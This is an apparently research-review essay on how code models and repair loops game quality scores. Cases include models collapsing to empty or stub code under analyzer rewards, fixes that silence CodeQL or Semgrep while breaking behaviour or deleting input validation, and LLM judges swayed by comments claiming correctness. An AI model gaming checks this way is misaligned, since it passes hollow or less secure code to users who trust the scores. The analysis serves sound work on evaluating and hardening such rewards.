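Training a model on a single quality score can cause two kinds of harm. In a collapse, the model stops attempting the task and writes something trivial that scores perfectly. In a trade-off, it still writes real programs, but they get worse in some respect that the score leaves out. Anyone who reads a few outputs will notice a collapse, and almost any correctness check will catch it, but a trade-off can go unnoticed until somebody measures the quality that suffered.

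The smallest model appears to have collapsed on APPS+. Of its 519 programs, 518 passed the type check but only 23 solved the task, down from 102 before training. Yao and colleagues don't show these programs or say how many were empty, so some may have been real attempts that had correct types but gave wrong answers.

The largest model didn't collapse. It solved 293 of the APPS+ tasks, 13 fewer than before, while the number of programs that passed the type check rose from 82 to 490. An empty program can't solve a task, so at least 293 of its programs weren't empty. On SecCodePLT+ it solved slightly more tasks than before. The ablation therefore shows less damage than the early experiments, and the damage depends heavily on model size.

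The paper's clearest trade-off appeared when Yao and colleagues did the opposite and rewarded only unit tests. On SafeSQL, the 7B model went from 55 correct programs to 74, out of 85, but the number of programs without an injection vulnerability fell from 75 to 5. The smaller models changed in much the same way, and fewer than one in ten of their programs were free of such vulnerabilities. An unsafe query, which pastes in the user's text, still returns the right rows in an ordinary test, so the tests didn't favour safe queries. That doesn't explain why the models moved away from safe queries, but perhaps unsafe ones are slightly easier to get right.

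Other ways of training for security can also make code less correct. Yao and colleagues tested SafeCoder and SVEN, two methods that train a model on examples of secure code. Both reduced correctness on SafeSQL at every model size, but slightly increased it on SecCodePLT+. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared several earlier methods on a measure that weights security by correctness. Many of the trained models scored 14% to 54% lower than the originals.

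### Why reinforcement learning finds empty code

When only quality counts, an empty file gets full marks on every task. To get the same reward by writing a real program, a model has to work out the right types or the right safeguard for each new task. Yao and colleagues used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an output more likely if it scored better than expected. Every task pushes the model towards the same empty file, while what it has to learn about types and safeguards differs from one program to the next.

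Training can lead a model to write nearly empty files even if it never produces an empty one by chance. Suppose that each line of code has a 5% chance of triggering a finding. A 20-line program then passes the detector 36% of the time, a 10-line program 60% and a 2-line program 90%. Shorter programs score better on average, so training can favour them from the start and gradually shorten the code until almost nothing is left.

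The usual safeguards against this were weak. REAL's penalty for code that doesn't run has no effect, because a Python file that contains only comments runs without an error. Yao and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, but with a coefficient of only 0.001. If a model always gives one particular answer, and the original model would have given that answer with probability p, the drift penalty is

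0.001 × ln(1/p)

The penalty is about 0.02 for an answer that the original model would have given once in a billion attempts. On APPS+, the smallest model could raise its average quality reward from 0.22 to 1 by always writing empty code, so the penalty would hardly matter.

The same reasoning may explain why the larger models did better, though Yao and colleagues don't discuss this. A 7B model can probably already write type declarations, so it can earn the reward by adding them to the program it would have written anyway. Once nearly all of its programs score 1, their rewards barely differ, so further training changes the model little. A 0.5B model is worse at writing correct types, so writing less code may be a faster way for it to reach a high score.

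Wu and colleagues designed their reward with this problem in mind, noting that empty code "would always be 'safe'". They considered unit tests too expensive to write for their 24,000 training prompts, so they compared each program with the one the model wrote before training. A program earns 2 points if a separate model finds no vulnerability. It earns another point if its line count is between 30% below and 50% above the earlier version's, and loses 2 points if it is less than half as long. The reward also includes a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the two programs are in structure.

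If these parts are simply added, an empty program scores 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, while an insecure program of the usual length and structure scores about 2, so the reward no longer favours empty code. But length and structure are weak evidence that a program works, so this reward discourages collapse into empty code much more reliably than it protects correctness.

### What the combined reward achieved

With REAL's combined reward, far more programs were both correct and clean than with either reward alone:

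| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Quality only | Tests only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | SecCodePLT+ | 3.7% | 7.3% | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| 0.5B | SafeSQL | 20.0% | 35.3% | 2.4% | 69.4% |
| 0.5B | APPS+ | 5.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% | 29.1% |
| 3B | SecCodePLT+ | 11.0% | 12.2% | 20.7% | 60.4% |
| 3B | SafeSQL | 27.1% | 55.3% | 5.9% | 84.7% |
| 3B | APPS+ | 9.8% | 44.3% | 11.4% | 52.4% |
| 7B | SecCodePLT+ | 11.0% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 61.6% |
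| 7B | SafeSQL | 58.8% | 63.5% | 3.5% | 85.9% |
| 7B | APPS+ | 10.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% | 62.0% |

Yao and colleagues write that the joint figure "drops significantly" when they reward only one side, which is true relative to the combined reward. Compared with the untrained model, however, training on quality alone raised the joint figure in eight of the nine rows. The exception is the apparent collapse on APPS+.

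In some cases the combined reward did not reduce correctness. On APPS+, the 7B model solved 66.7% of the tasks with either the combined reward or tests alone, but 92% of its programs were clean with the combined reward, compared with 15% with tests alone. On SecCodePLT+, the combined reward lowered the smallest model's correctness from 73.2% to 58.5%. Training that model on secure reference solutions gave a better joint result on this benchmark than REAL, 45.7% compared with 39.6%.

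Yao and colleagues report that the quality reward levelled off before the test reward did. This makes sense, since one safe pattern works for many queries while the logic differs each time. They show the same order in the smallest model's answers to one SafeSQL task. At first the model pasted user input into the query and treated an "or" in the task as "and". Later it passed the input safely, but the query was still wrong, and it fixed the logic only near the end of training.

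But an average doesn't rule out trivial code. The parcel function that always returns 0 earns 0.5, as much as a working function without types. A model that can't solve a task loses no reward by submitting a clean stub. After training with the combined reward, about two thirds of the smallest model's APPS+ programs were clean but wrong. Some of these could be stubs, which neither the type check nor the tests would reveal.

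The larger problem, which the QRS experiments share, is that Yao and colleagues graded quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward. The test tasks were new, but a score of 100% on SafeSQL means only that the detector found no problems in 85 programs.

Yao and colleagues had an independent measure of security, because SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL both come with safety tests that run the code and check whether an attack succeeds. They used these tests as an alternative reward and found that the detector worked better. On SecCodePLT+, 83% of the 7B model's programs were clean after training with the detector, and 47% after training with the safety tests. But both figures come from the detector, so this comparison favours the model trained on it. The difference in correctness, 75.6% against 63.4%, is more convincing because it was measured with unit tests. Running the safety tests on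 both models' programs would have shown whether the security gains were real.

Such a check is worth having. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) compares four sources of security feedback in a repair loop, grading the code both by each source's own verdicts and by hidden tests. Feedback from CodeQL, a widely used static analyzer, improved hidden-test results less than the best source did, and feedback from an LLM judge barely improved them. Even with the best source, results on its own verdicts improved by 33.3 points, while the share of programs that passed the hidden tests for both function and security rose by 25.2 points. Kadam likewise found that security techniques reduce detector findings far more often than they produce more code that is both working and secure.

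### Optimising one metric at a time

REAL rewards only two things, while later projects have built rewards from many more quality measures. An older experiment shows what can happen to a set of measures when only one of them counts. In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) developed a search method called ORPS and tested it mainly on models from 2024. ORPS never changes a model's weights. In each of up to five rounds, the model writes up to 20 new versions of each solution it is working on. ORPS runs them and measures their performance, the model then criticises and rates them, and ORPS keeps the three with the highest scores for the next round. The measurements and the model's ratings each make up half of the score.

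Normally, the measurements include correctness and a range of other metrics. For one experiment, Yu and colleagues rewarded a single metric at a time. Three of the metrics describe the code itself: cyclomatic complexity, Cognitive Complexity and the number of nodes in the syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from a program. The other four describe how the program runs:

- execution time
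- the number of processor instructions
- branch mispredictions, where the processor guesses wrongly which way a condition will go
- page faults, where the program needs memory that isn't immediately available

Each metric improved a lot when it was the one rewarded, but others got much worse. Yu and colleagues plot the changes relative to a baseline and call the losses severe, but they don't discuss individual figures. Rewarding a smaller syntax tree or lower cyclomatic complexity often made execution speed and instruction counts much worse. Rewarding speed often produced obfuscated or redundant code.

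Low complexity can conflict with speed. For example, a program can check whether a sorted list contains a number with `return x in items`, which has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and very few nodes. On a list of a million numbers, it may need a million comparisons. A binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, needs about 20, but it requires a loop and a condition. A program search that rewards only low complexity will choose the slow version every time. Many programmers would also choose it for a short list, so the metric isn't always wrong, but it doesn't account for when speed matters.

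The slower program still does its job, so this is a trade-off rather than a collapse. It is less clear whether every program in the experiment still works, because the discussion of the results doesn't mention correctness. Yu and colleagues write that the model "overfits to the given reward signal". But the model's weights didn't change, so a simpler explanation is that the search kept whichever programs scored best on the chosen metric, even if they were slow or unreadable.

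Even closely related metrics don't always improve together. When Kadam re-tested efficiency techniques in 2026, execution got faster but instruction counts did not improve in about half of the cases. Execution time varies with the machine and its other workload, so part of such a gain may be noise.

### Steering a model towards three measures

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, try to change the comment density, naming and cyclomatic complexity of generated code without training or search. They alter the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. To find out how to encourage comments, they give the model pairs of programs that differ only in how well commented they are, subtract one program's activations from the other's, and use a statistical method to find the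 direction in which these differences vary most. They do the same for naming and complexity.

While the model answers, they add all three directions to its activations h:

h ← h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

Each d is a direction, and each c sets how strongly to push the model that way. If the directions overlap, pushing the model towards more comments may also change the names or the structure. Gao and colleagues therefore choose the three directions together and require them to be at right angles.

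They tested this on three models with 13 to 14 billion parameters and report that each direction had the dominant effect on its own measure. The other two measures may still have changed, because right angles remove the overlap where the directions enter the model, but later layers can mix them again. Their formula for the minimum improvement includes a term for harm from unrelated directions.

The measurements are also indirect. Gao and colleagues asked the steered models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program had a high comment density. They also found that readable versions of a program had become more probable relative to unreadable ones. But a model can become better at recognising comments without writing more of them, and they report no human ratings.

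Correctness fell as the steering grew stronger, so this is also a trade-off, but the loss was small (0.28% to 0.95%) at the settings that Gao and colleagues recommend. These figures come from multiple-choice questions in which the model picked the correct program out of four, so they are weak evidence of how correct the model's own programs would be.

Their training examples also show how easily a measure of comments can reward a comment that only repeats the code. One example is a function that reverses the words in a sentence, and its body is a single line, `return ' '.join(reversed(s.split()))`. The well-commented version adds a comment above that line explaining that the code splits the string into words, reverses their order and joins them with spaces.

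## Repairing code until a static analyzer is satisfied

REAL used an analyzer's results as a training reward. Another method needs less compute and keeps the model's weights fixed. It feeds the analyzer's report back to the model, which revises the code until the report is empty or it reaches the round limit.

*Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) describes an early loop for repairing Python code with a static analyzer. Bandit, which searches for common vulnerabilities, produces a report on the model's program, and the model uses it to propose fixes. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered the share of vulnerable programs written by GPT-4 from 40.2% to 7.4%, compared with 25.1% for direct prompting. Kadam attributes much of the gain to sampling several candidate fixes at a time.

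The loop stops when the report is empty, so an empty report becomes the objective. A report can become empty because the model fixed the problem or because the code no longer matches any rule. For example, the detector used in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) labels code secure if it matches none of the vulnerability patterns on a list. Few studies look for side effects on other qualities. Of the 124 studies of tool-feedback loops in Kadam's review, 94 also measured correctness, but only 12 measured a quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

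### Fixes that developers rejected

In *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023), Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues asked developers to judge fixes that had already passed an analyzer. Their tool, CORE, uses two language models. The proposer, GPT-3.5-Turbo, receives a flagged file, the warnings and the fix that the analyzer's documentation recommends, and writes ten candidate revisions. CORE runs the analyzer again and discards candidates that still trigger the warning. The ranker, GPT-4, compares each remaining candidate with the original file and scores the changes from 0 (strong reject) to 3 (strong accept). The proposer gets only one round, so CORE is closer to best-of-n than to a long feedback loop.

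One of the CodeQL checks in the study concerns classes that add data to an existing type:

```python
class PriceTable(dict):
    def __init__(self, prices, currency):
        super().__init__(prices)
        self.currency = currency
```

Python compares two of these tables by their prices alone, so a table in euros equals a table in dollars with the same numbers. CodeQL warns that the class adds an attribute without defining its own comparison method, `__eq__`. Either of these lines, as the body of that method, removes the warning:

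```python
return super().__eq__(other) and self.currency == other.currency
return self.currency == other.currency
```

The upper line compares prices and currencies. The lower line ignores prices, so any two tables priced in euros count as equal. Wadhwa and colleagues mention a revision like the lower line as an example of code that passes CodeQL's check without resolving the issue. Other revisions fix the comparison but also change an unrelated method.

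The CORE user study used 520 Python files from public GitHub projects, ten for each of 52 CodeQL checks. CORE produced at least one revision that passed CodeQL for 453 of these files, and 2,397 such revisions in total. Fifteen Python developers with one to three years of experience accepted or rejected the revisions, with one developer per revision. They rejected 1,321, or 55.11%.

The 55% of revisions that developers rejected may include some that didn't game the analyzer. Wadhwa and colleagues don't count the reasons for rejection, but they told the developers to reject any revision that renamed a variable, removed a print statement or sped up a calculation, even if it also fixed the problem. The developers also had to reject anything they were unsure about, and some fixes were hard to check, such as replacing `import *` in a large file with a list of everything the file needs. The result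 looks better per file, since developers accepted at least one revision for 320 of the 453 files.

The ranker removed some of the bad revisions:

| Revisions shown to developers | Accepted | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that passed CodeQL | 1,076 | 1,321 | 55.1% |
| Without the ranker's rejects | 1,004 | 980 | 49.4% |
| Only the ranker's strong accepts | 921 | 835 | 47.6% |

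The abstract states that the ranker reduced false positives by 25.8%, which matches the middle row (341 fewer out of 1,321). Showing only strong accepts would cut them by 36.8%, although the paper describes this reduction as close to 25%. It would also hide 155 revisions that developers accepted. The ranker's rejections were fairly reliable, since developers agreed with 83% of them. But developers accepted not much more than half of the revisions it rated as strong accepts, even though both worked from the same rubric.

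This affects how to read the Java results, because no developers reviewed those fixes. CORE fixed 76.8% of the Java files, as judged by the ranker and a different analyzer, SonarQube. The corresponding figure for Python was 82.1%, which fell to 59.2% when a developer also had to accept the fix. Newer models would probably make fewer unnecessary changes than GPT-3.5 did, but a fix like the lower `__eq__` line would still pass the check.

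### Deleted code with a perfect score

Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that a model could pass a check by deleting the code completely. Kadam's list of documented cases of analyzer gaming includes deleted code that received a perfect maintainability score.

The formula for the Maintainability Index makes this result unsurprising. The original parcel function scores 71 on the rescaled index. If its body is just `return 0`, the function has one operator and one operand, a volume of 2, a complexity of 1 and two lines, which gives

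(171 − 5.2 ln 2 − 0.23 − 16.2 ln 2) × 100 / 171 ≈ 91

An empty function has no operators or operands, so its volume is zero. As the volume approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which makes the index rise without limit. A tool that caps the index at 100 would naturally give an empty function a score of 100.

Adding a second measure doesn't necessarily help. *PreMaQ* (2026), which is about predicting the quality of generated code before a model writes it, pairs the index with a Code Smell Score from 0 to 10. The score depends on the number of linter messages and the number of statements in the program, and code that triggers no messages loses no points. Both measures only subtract points for what the code contains, so neither penalises a program for leaving out required work.

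Removing warnings may not improve much else, even when the code still works. In *REFINE* (2026), a group of agents refactored code with guidance from an analyzer. The agents reduced the number of code smells with all three model configurations, and the largest reductions were among the major smells. But maintainability, testability, code length and average method length did not improve consistently. The paper concludes that a reduction in smells should not be treated as a proxy for better overall quality.

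### Adding tests to the loop

Kadam found that analyzer loops mainly preserved correctness when they had a gate based on tests or a fitness score. Most of the loops without one either lost correctness or didn't measure it. Blyth and colleagues built a loop with a gate that looks very strict. GPT-4o writes a Python program for each of 470 tasks. Bandit checks the program for security problems, and the linter Pylint checks it for likely errors, poor structure and breaches of style conventions. Each security issue has a weight of 10, 20 or 30, depending on its severity, and each Pylint issue has a weight of 3. The fitness of a program is

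fitness = −(sum of the weights) if it passes all its tests, and −∞ otherwise

A working program with one medium security issue and two missing docstrings (the descriptions at the top of a function or file) has a fitness of −(20 + 3 + 3) = −26. Adding the docstrings raises it to −20. An empty program has no issues but fails the tests, so its fitness is −∞.

In each round, the loop selects some of the issues, favouring those with high weights, and inserts their descriptions into the code at the relevant lines. GPT-4o rewrites the program, and the loop keeps the new version if its fitness is at least as high. Blyth and colleagues ran this for up to ten rounds with different numbers of issues per round:

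| Issues shown per round | Flagged by Bandit | With convention issues | Passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.76% → 15.32% | 85.56% → 32.60% | 36.76% → 47.48% |
| 2 | 45.05% → 13.41% | 85.93% → 18.24% | 36.7% → 46.59% |
| 3 | 42.67% → 13.79% | 86.99% → 13.57% | 35.67% → 46.61% |
| 5 | 44.64% → 14.89% | 85.78% → 11.38% | 37.2% → 47.48% |
| All | 44.74% → 14.25% | 84.21% → 12.28% | 38.16% → 47.81% |

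The largest fall in Bandit findings, from 45.05% to 13.41%, came with a rise in the pass rate from 36.7% to 46.59%. In the run where GPT-4o saw all the issues at once, the pass rates were 38.16% and 47.81%.

The higher pass rate is weak evidence about the effect of the analyzer feedback. The gate never replaces a program that passes with one that fails, so the pass rate can't go down. It probably went up because the loop also gives GPT-4o the error details when a program fails its tests. Running the loop with the test errors but without the analyzer reports would have separated the two effects.

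*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) includes a control of this kind. After each change, a placebo group of coding agents received only general instructions, while other groups received the same instructions plus a report on complexity, test coverage or both. In one analysis, agents given both reports produced code with 4.59% less erosion, a measure of structural decline, than the placebo group. Their rate of successful fixes was only 0.5 points higher, well within the margin of error. The measures differ from those in the Bandit experiment, but the effect is far smaller than one might expect from that experiment's before-and-after figures.

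The gate also has no effect when the old and new versions both fail the tests, because the loop then keeps the one with the lower total weight. In the run with two issues per round, 63.3% of the programs failed at the start and 53.4% still failed at the end. While a program fails, the loop optimises only the analyzers' reports, so an empty file would replace any failing program that had even one issue. Blyth and colleagues don't report how many of the failing programs were trivial. They also don't give separate Bandit results for the programs that passed, so the entire fall in Bandit findings could, in principle, have come from programs that don't work.

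One of their own examples shows how this can happen. The program counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies, and Bandit warns that it builds the query from text. GPT-4o replaced the first of these lines with the second:

```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The replacement resembles the safe query for hotel rooms in the previous section, where the question mark stood for a price. But SQLite, the database in this example, accepts a question mark only in place of a value, not a table name, so the new query always fails. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved and don't mention that the function has stopped working. A test with a real table would expose the mistake, but the gate would reject the new version only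 if the old one had passed that test.

Some of the readability gains are also easy to achieve. GPT-4o resolved 83% to 89% of the warnings about missing docstrings, but Pylint doesn't check whether a docstring is accurate or useful. The weights let gains in one quality offset losses in another. Removing one medium security issue outweighs adding six Pylint issues, which may be reasonable but would count as a loss on a readability score alone.

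As with REAL, Blyth and colleagues used the same tools to guide the changes and to evaluate them. They introduce CodeQL as a further security check but report no results from it. The tests weren't independent either, because the loop used them to decide which programs to keep. In Kadam's 2026 re-run of an analyzer loop, correctness on one benchmark's hidden tests fell by up to 9.94 points despite a gate based on public tests.

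### A gate that didn't protect security

Repeated revision can weaken security even when nobody is optimising for an analyzer's report. In one experiment that Kadam reviews, GPT-4o revised ten secure C and Java programs to improve them, and critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. An obvious remedy is to run an analyzer after every round and reject any change that adds a finding.

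Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, tested this remedy on 24 short Python and Java programs that already contained defences against attacks. They asked models to revise each program over ten rounds, with a separate series for each of four kinds of request: add features, improve performance, strengthen security or make vaguely described improvements. This gives 96 series per model. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an LLM judge, then counted the security weaknesses in the original and final versions. Chen and colleagues call an increase in this count latent security degradation, because the analyzer may not report it. The count is noisy but independent, because the judge played no part in accepting changes.

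The table shows how many GPT-5-Nano series ended with worse code. Semgrep is the static analyzer, and its column counts only critical and high-severity findings.

| Condition for keeping a change | Worse according to Semgrep | Worse according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| No new Semgrep findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| All tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Both | 0% | 12.5% |

According to the judge, more programs became less secure with the analyzer gate than without it, even though the gate worked perfectly by Semgrep's count. Tests didn't solve the problem either, and both gates together did no better than no gate.

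The model added and deleted 71,348 lines with the Semgrep gate and 71,998 without any gate. With the test gate, which had the highest rate of degradation, it changed only 40,977. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and therefore attempt larger changes.

The increase may also be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 12 and 20 series out of 96, and a simple significance test on those counts gives p ≈ 0.12. There is stronger evidence that the gate failed to prevent the damage than that it caused more.

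Three examples, which Chen and colleagues checked by hand, show what kind of damage Semgrep missed:

- Asked to simplify a program, the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The database queries were still safe against SQL injection, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported anything, but nothing checked the input before it reached them.
- Asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discards errors.
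- Asked to add a shortcut for administrators, it created a route around the permission checks.

Rules can catch some of this. Pylint, for example, warns about code that catches overly general errors, so another analyzer might have flagged the discarded errors. The deleted function is a harder case. Suppose the parcel function begins by rejecting impossible weights:

```python
if not 0 < weight <= 30:
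    raise ValueError("weight must be between 0 and 30 kg")
```

Without these two lines, the function charges 4 for a parcel that weighs −3 kilograms, but the remaining code contains no suspicious pattern. A rule that inspects only the current version can't distinguish a program that has lost a defence from one that never had it. Comparing findings before and after the change shows no difference either, because the deleted lines never triggered a finding. A test suite that uses only realistic weights will still pass, and both cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index will improve.

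An analyzer can require a defence if somebody writes a rule specifying where it must appear. For example, REAL's detector checks for a safeguard between user input and a database call. But code passes such a rule with one adequate safeguard, so the rule won't flag a model's removal of a second layer of protection. Some programmers might consider that second layer redundant, so the judge's count partly reflects a view about how much protection a program should have.

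Chen and colleagues' solution, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, lists the defences and protects them directly. Before each round, it searches the current code for functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, patterns such as `raise ValueError`, and functions that guard sensitive operations. It rejects changes that remove the most important of these, fail a test, add a serious Semgrep finding or alter too many lines. It then gives the model an explanation of what went wrong. With this system, the judge found more weaknesses than before in only two of the 96 series (2.1%).

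That difference is too large to be due to chance, but part of it may come from the system making fewer changes. The model completed 77% of the tasks with the full system and all of them without protection. When the retries run out, the system keeps the old version, which can't have become less secure, so rejecting every change would give a degradation rate of zero. Chen and colleagues also tested the system with some parts switched off, but they report only Semgrep's results for those versions, so it is unclear how much the list of defences contributed to the judge's result.

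The list also depends on rules. For a protected function, it records the name, parameters and return type. If a model keeps `validate_user_input` but empties its body, all three stay the same, and the system would catch the change only if another rule covered the deleted lines.

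## How far quality scores match human readers and later maintenance

The gaming described so far exploited gaps between a score and the quality it is meant to represent. These gaps exist even when nobody is optimising for the score, so researchers can measure them in ordinary code by comparing its scores with readers' ratings or with what happens when someone later changes it.

Most of these studies report a correlation. It is 1 if score and rating rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Pearson's version uses the values themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order. If scores and ratings are roughly normal, a score with correlation r picks the more readable of two random snippets with probability

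1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as a coin toss. A correlation of 0.25 gives 58%, 0.5 gives 67% and 0.75 gives 77%.

Readers don't fully agree with each other either. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) cites earlier studies in which a rater's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the average rating. A quality score that correlates with the average at 0.5 therefore does about as well as one human reader. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports more agreement among developers with similar professional backgrounds. It also identifies code length and an understandable goal as promising indicators of readability, though code length is much easier to compute than whether the goal is clear.

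### Readability models

*Back to the Future* compares several scores with six sets of human ratings, which together cover 1,100 pieces of code. Posnett, Scalabrino and Dorn are older statistical models, named after their lead developers, that compute readability from features of the code. Mi is a neural network. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol are recent language models used as judges, and BTTF is the paper's own model. The table shows Spearman correlations for three of the six sets and the average for all six.

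| Score | Buse: short snippets | Schnappinger: whole classes | JetBrains: Java snippets | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posnett | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Scalabrino | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Dorn | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Mi | 0.64 | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.28 |
| Number of statements | −0.14 | −0.57 | −0.28 | −0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
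| BTTF | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The correlations for the number of statements are negative because readers tend to find longer code harder to read. For whole classes, counting statements matches readers' judgments about as well as Dorn's model does and better than Scalabrino's. This supports Van Deursen's complaint that one might as well count lines as use the Maintainability Index.

The older models do much worse on the JetBrains set. Its 119 snippets very probably come from the 2024 study of Java readability models, which used 120 methods that a language model had written for Code Golf, a game of writing the shortest possible program. In that study, interviews with 15 developers produced a list of 12 aspects of readability, which 390 programmers then used to label the methods. Scalabrino's model correlated moderately with the human ratings, and results for the others varied. According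 to the study, such low agreement limits the models' value as training objectives. If the two sets are the same, the older models are weakest on model-written code, which is the kind they would score in a feedback loop.

The averages overstate BTTF's lead. BTTF scores 0.87 on one of the six sets, which contains only 17 programs, all labelled by the BTTF team for its own development work. Without this set, its average falls to 0.59, compared with 0.53 for Posnett's model and 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The team also used all six sets to choose BTTF's features, although it fitted the model for each set without that set's ratings.

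*Back to the Future* also casts some doubt on average surprisal, which Archibald and Thijssen use in their composite score. It cites an earlier study in which average surprisal across a whole class predicted maintainability judgments less well than a line count did. *Back to the Future* instead measures surprisal in specific places, such as the start of each name and the least predictable fifth of the literal values, so a few baffling constants count heavily even if the rest of the code is routine.

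### Language models as judges

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, as judges of code readability. The models rated 656 snippets in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. The researchers varied the prompts and settings and collected more than 1.4 million ratings in a benchmark they call CoReEval.

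The Pearson correlation between language-model readability scores and human ratings was 0.25 in Java, 0.02 in Python and 0.00 in CUDA. Scalabrino's model, which handles only Java, reached 0.31. Archibald and Thijssen cite this benchmark as validating language models as readability judges, but correlations this low give little support for using them that way.

The newer judges in *Back to the Future* look much better, with Spearman correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on the same three datasets that CoReEval drew on. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies calculated their correlations, though some may be real progress. The correlation for Scalabrino's model, which is older and fixed, also rose from 0.27 to between 0.59 and 0.69, even though most of the Java snippets were the same. *Back to the Future* calculates correlations separately for each dataset, while CoReEval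 reports one figure per language, which mixes snippets from groups of raters who may have used the scale differently.

The judges in CoReEval were also more lenient than the human raters, calling 65.0% of the snippets readable compared with 43.7%. For CUDA snippets, the figures were 49.4% and 16.2%. Leniency alone doesn't change a ranking, so it matters little in best-of-n selection. It matters more in a feedback loop that stops at a threshold score, because the loop may end while people would still find the code hard to read.

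More recent judges can make the same mistake. *Back to the Future* describes a three-statement Java snippet that readers rated 2.6 out of 5 on average, near the bottom of its set. GPT-6.1 Sol reasonably criticised a one-letter name, unexplained numbers and true-or-false arguments, and a long final call, but then gave the snippet 18 out of 20, which barely reflected those criticisms.

Details unrelated to quality can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six language models whether programs correctly solved a programming problem. They used 200 problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They then made changes that didn't affect what the programs did, such as adding a comment or renaming variables.

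Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 19.3% of the incorrect Python programs in their original form, 34.7% when the researchers added a comment saying the code was correct, and 31.0% when they replaced the variable names with random letters. Longer names generally made judges more likely to accept a program. Comments that described the wrong task made them less likely to, and GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Asking the judges to write test cases first didn't solve the problem.

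These verdicts were on correctness and came from models that are now old, so they don't show how a current judge would rate readability. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, nearly always gives code a lower readability score when its names are made meaningless. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for code generation, repair and testing, found that they are still highly sensitive to presentation. It changed one cue in the prompt at a time and kept the code the same.

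### Length bias and comments

Length bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers even when the extra text isn't useful. Kadam cites evidence of it in language models used as judges and in reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score a model's output. In one study, longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward. Kadam notes that this research didn't examine code quality directly.

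For code, length bias matters most in comments and documentation. A model that pads a program with extra statements may break it, and a test suite might catch the mistake. Comments don't run, so requiring code to pass tests doesn't prevent a model from padding it with comments.

Comments also matter a lot to judges. Ouédraogo and colleagues counted the aspects of readability that judges mentioned when explaining their scores. Comments came first with 23.9% of mentions, followed by naming with 23.0%. Complexity made up 9.9% and clarity 7.7%. This count doesn't prove that comments raise a score, but *Back to the Future* provides some evidence that they do. GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score in 91.1% of cases when a program removed the comments from Java classes in well-maintained projects.

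That response is sensible because the comments in such projects are usually useful. A more relevant test would add useless comments and check whether the score rises. If it does, a feedback loop based on the score will reward comments such as `# add one to i` above `i += 1`.

Making a program longer doesn't always make an LLM judge more likely to accept it. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, adding an unused function made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to accept both correct and incorrect Python programs, but made GPT-4o less likely to accept either.

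The version of the Maintainability Index in *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards comments, adding 50 × sin(√(2.4 × CR)) points, where CR is the comment ratio. If CR is a fraction, raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds about 23.5 points to the unscaled index, whatever the comments contain. Splitting a function into three equal pieces adds as much. Removing comments before scoring, as Archibald and Thijssen do for surprisal, prevents this kind of gaming, but then good documentation doesn't raise the score either.

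### Static metrics that disagree

Different static metrics can also rank the same code in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues compared human solutions to 200 programming contest problems with solutions from 11 language models, each of which wrote 32 programs per problem. In Python, every model's code had a higher (worse) cyclomatic complexity than the human code, but ten of the 11 models scored better than the humans on the Maintainability Index. In C and C++, the two metrics mostly agreed, and the models scored better on both.

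The index and the complexity score can disagree because complexity has so little weight in the index. Disagreement is more likely with the version that includes a comment term, because contest programmers have little reason to write comments. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models' code tends to be easier to maintain, but their Python complexity figures could support the opposite conclusion.

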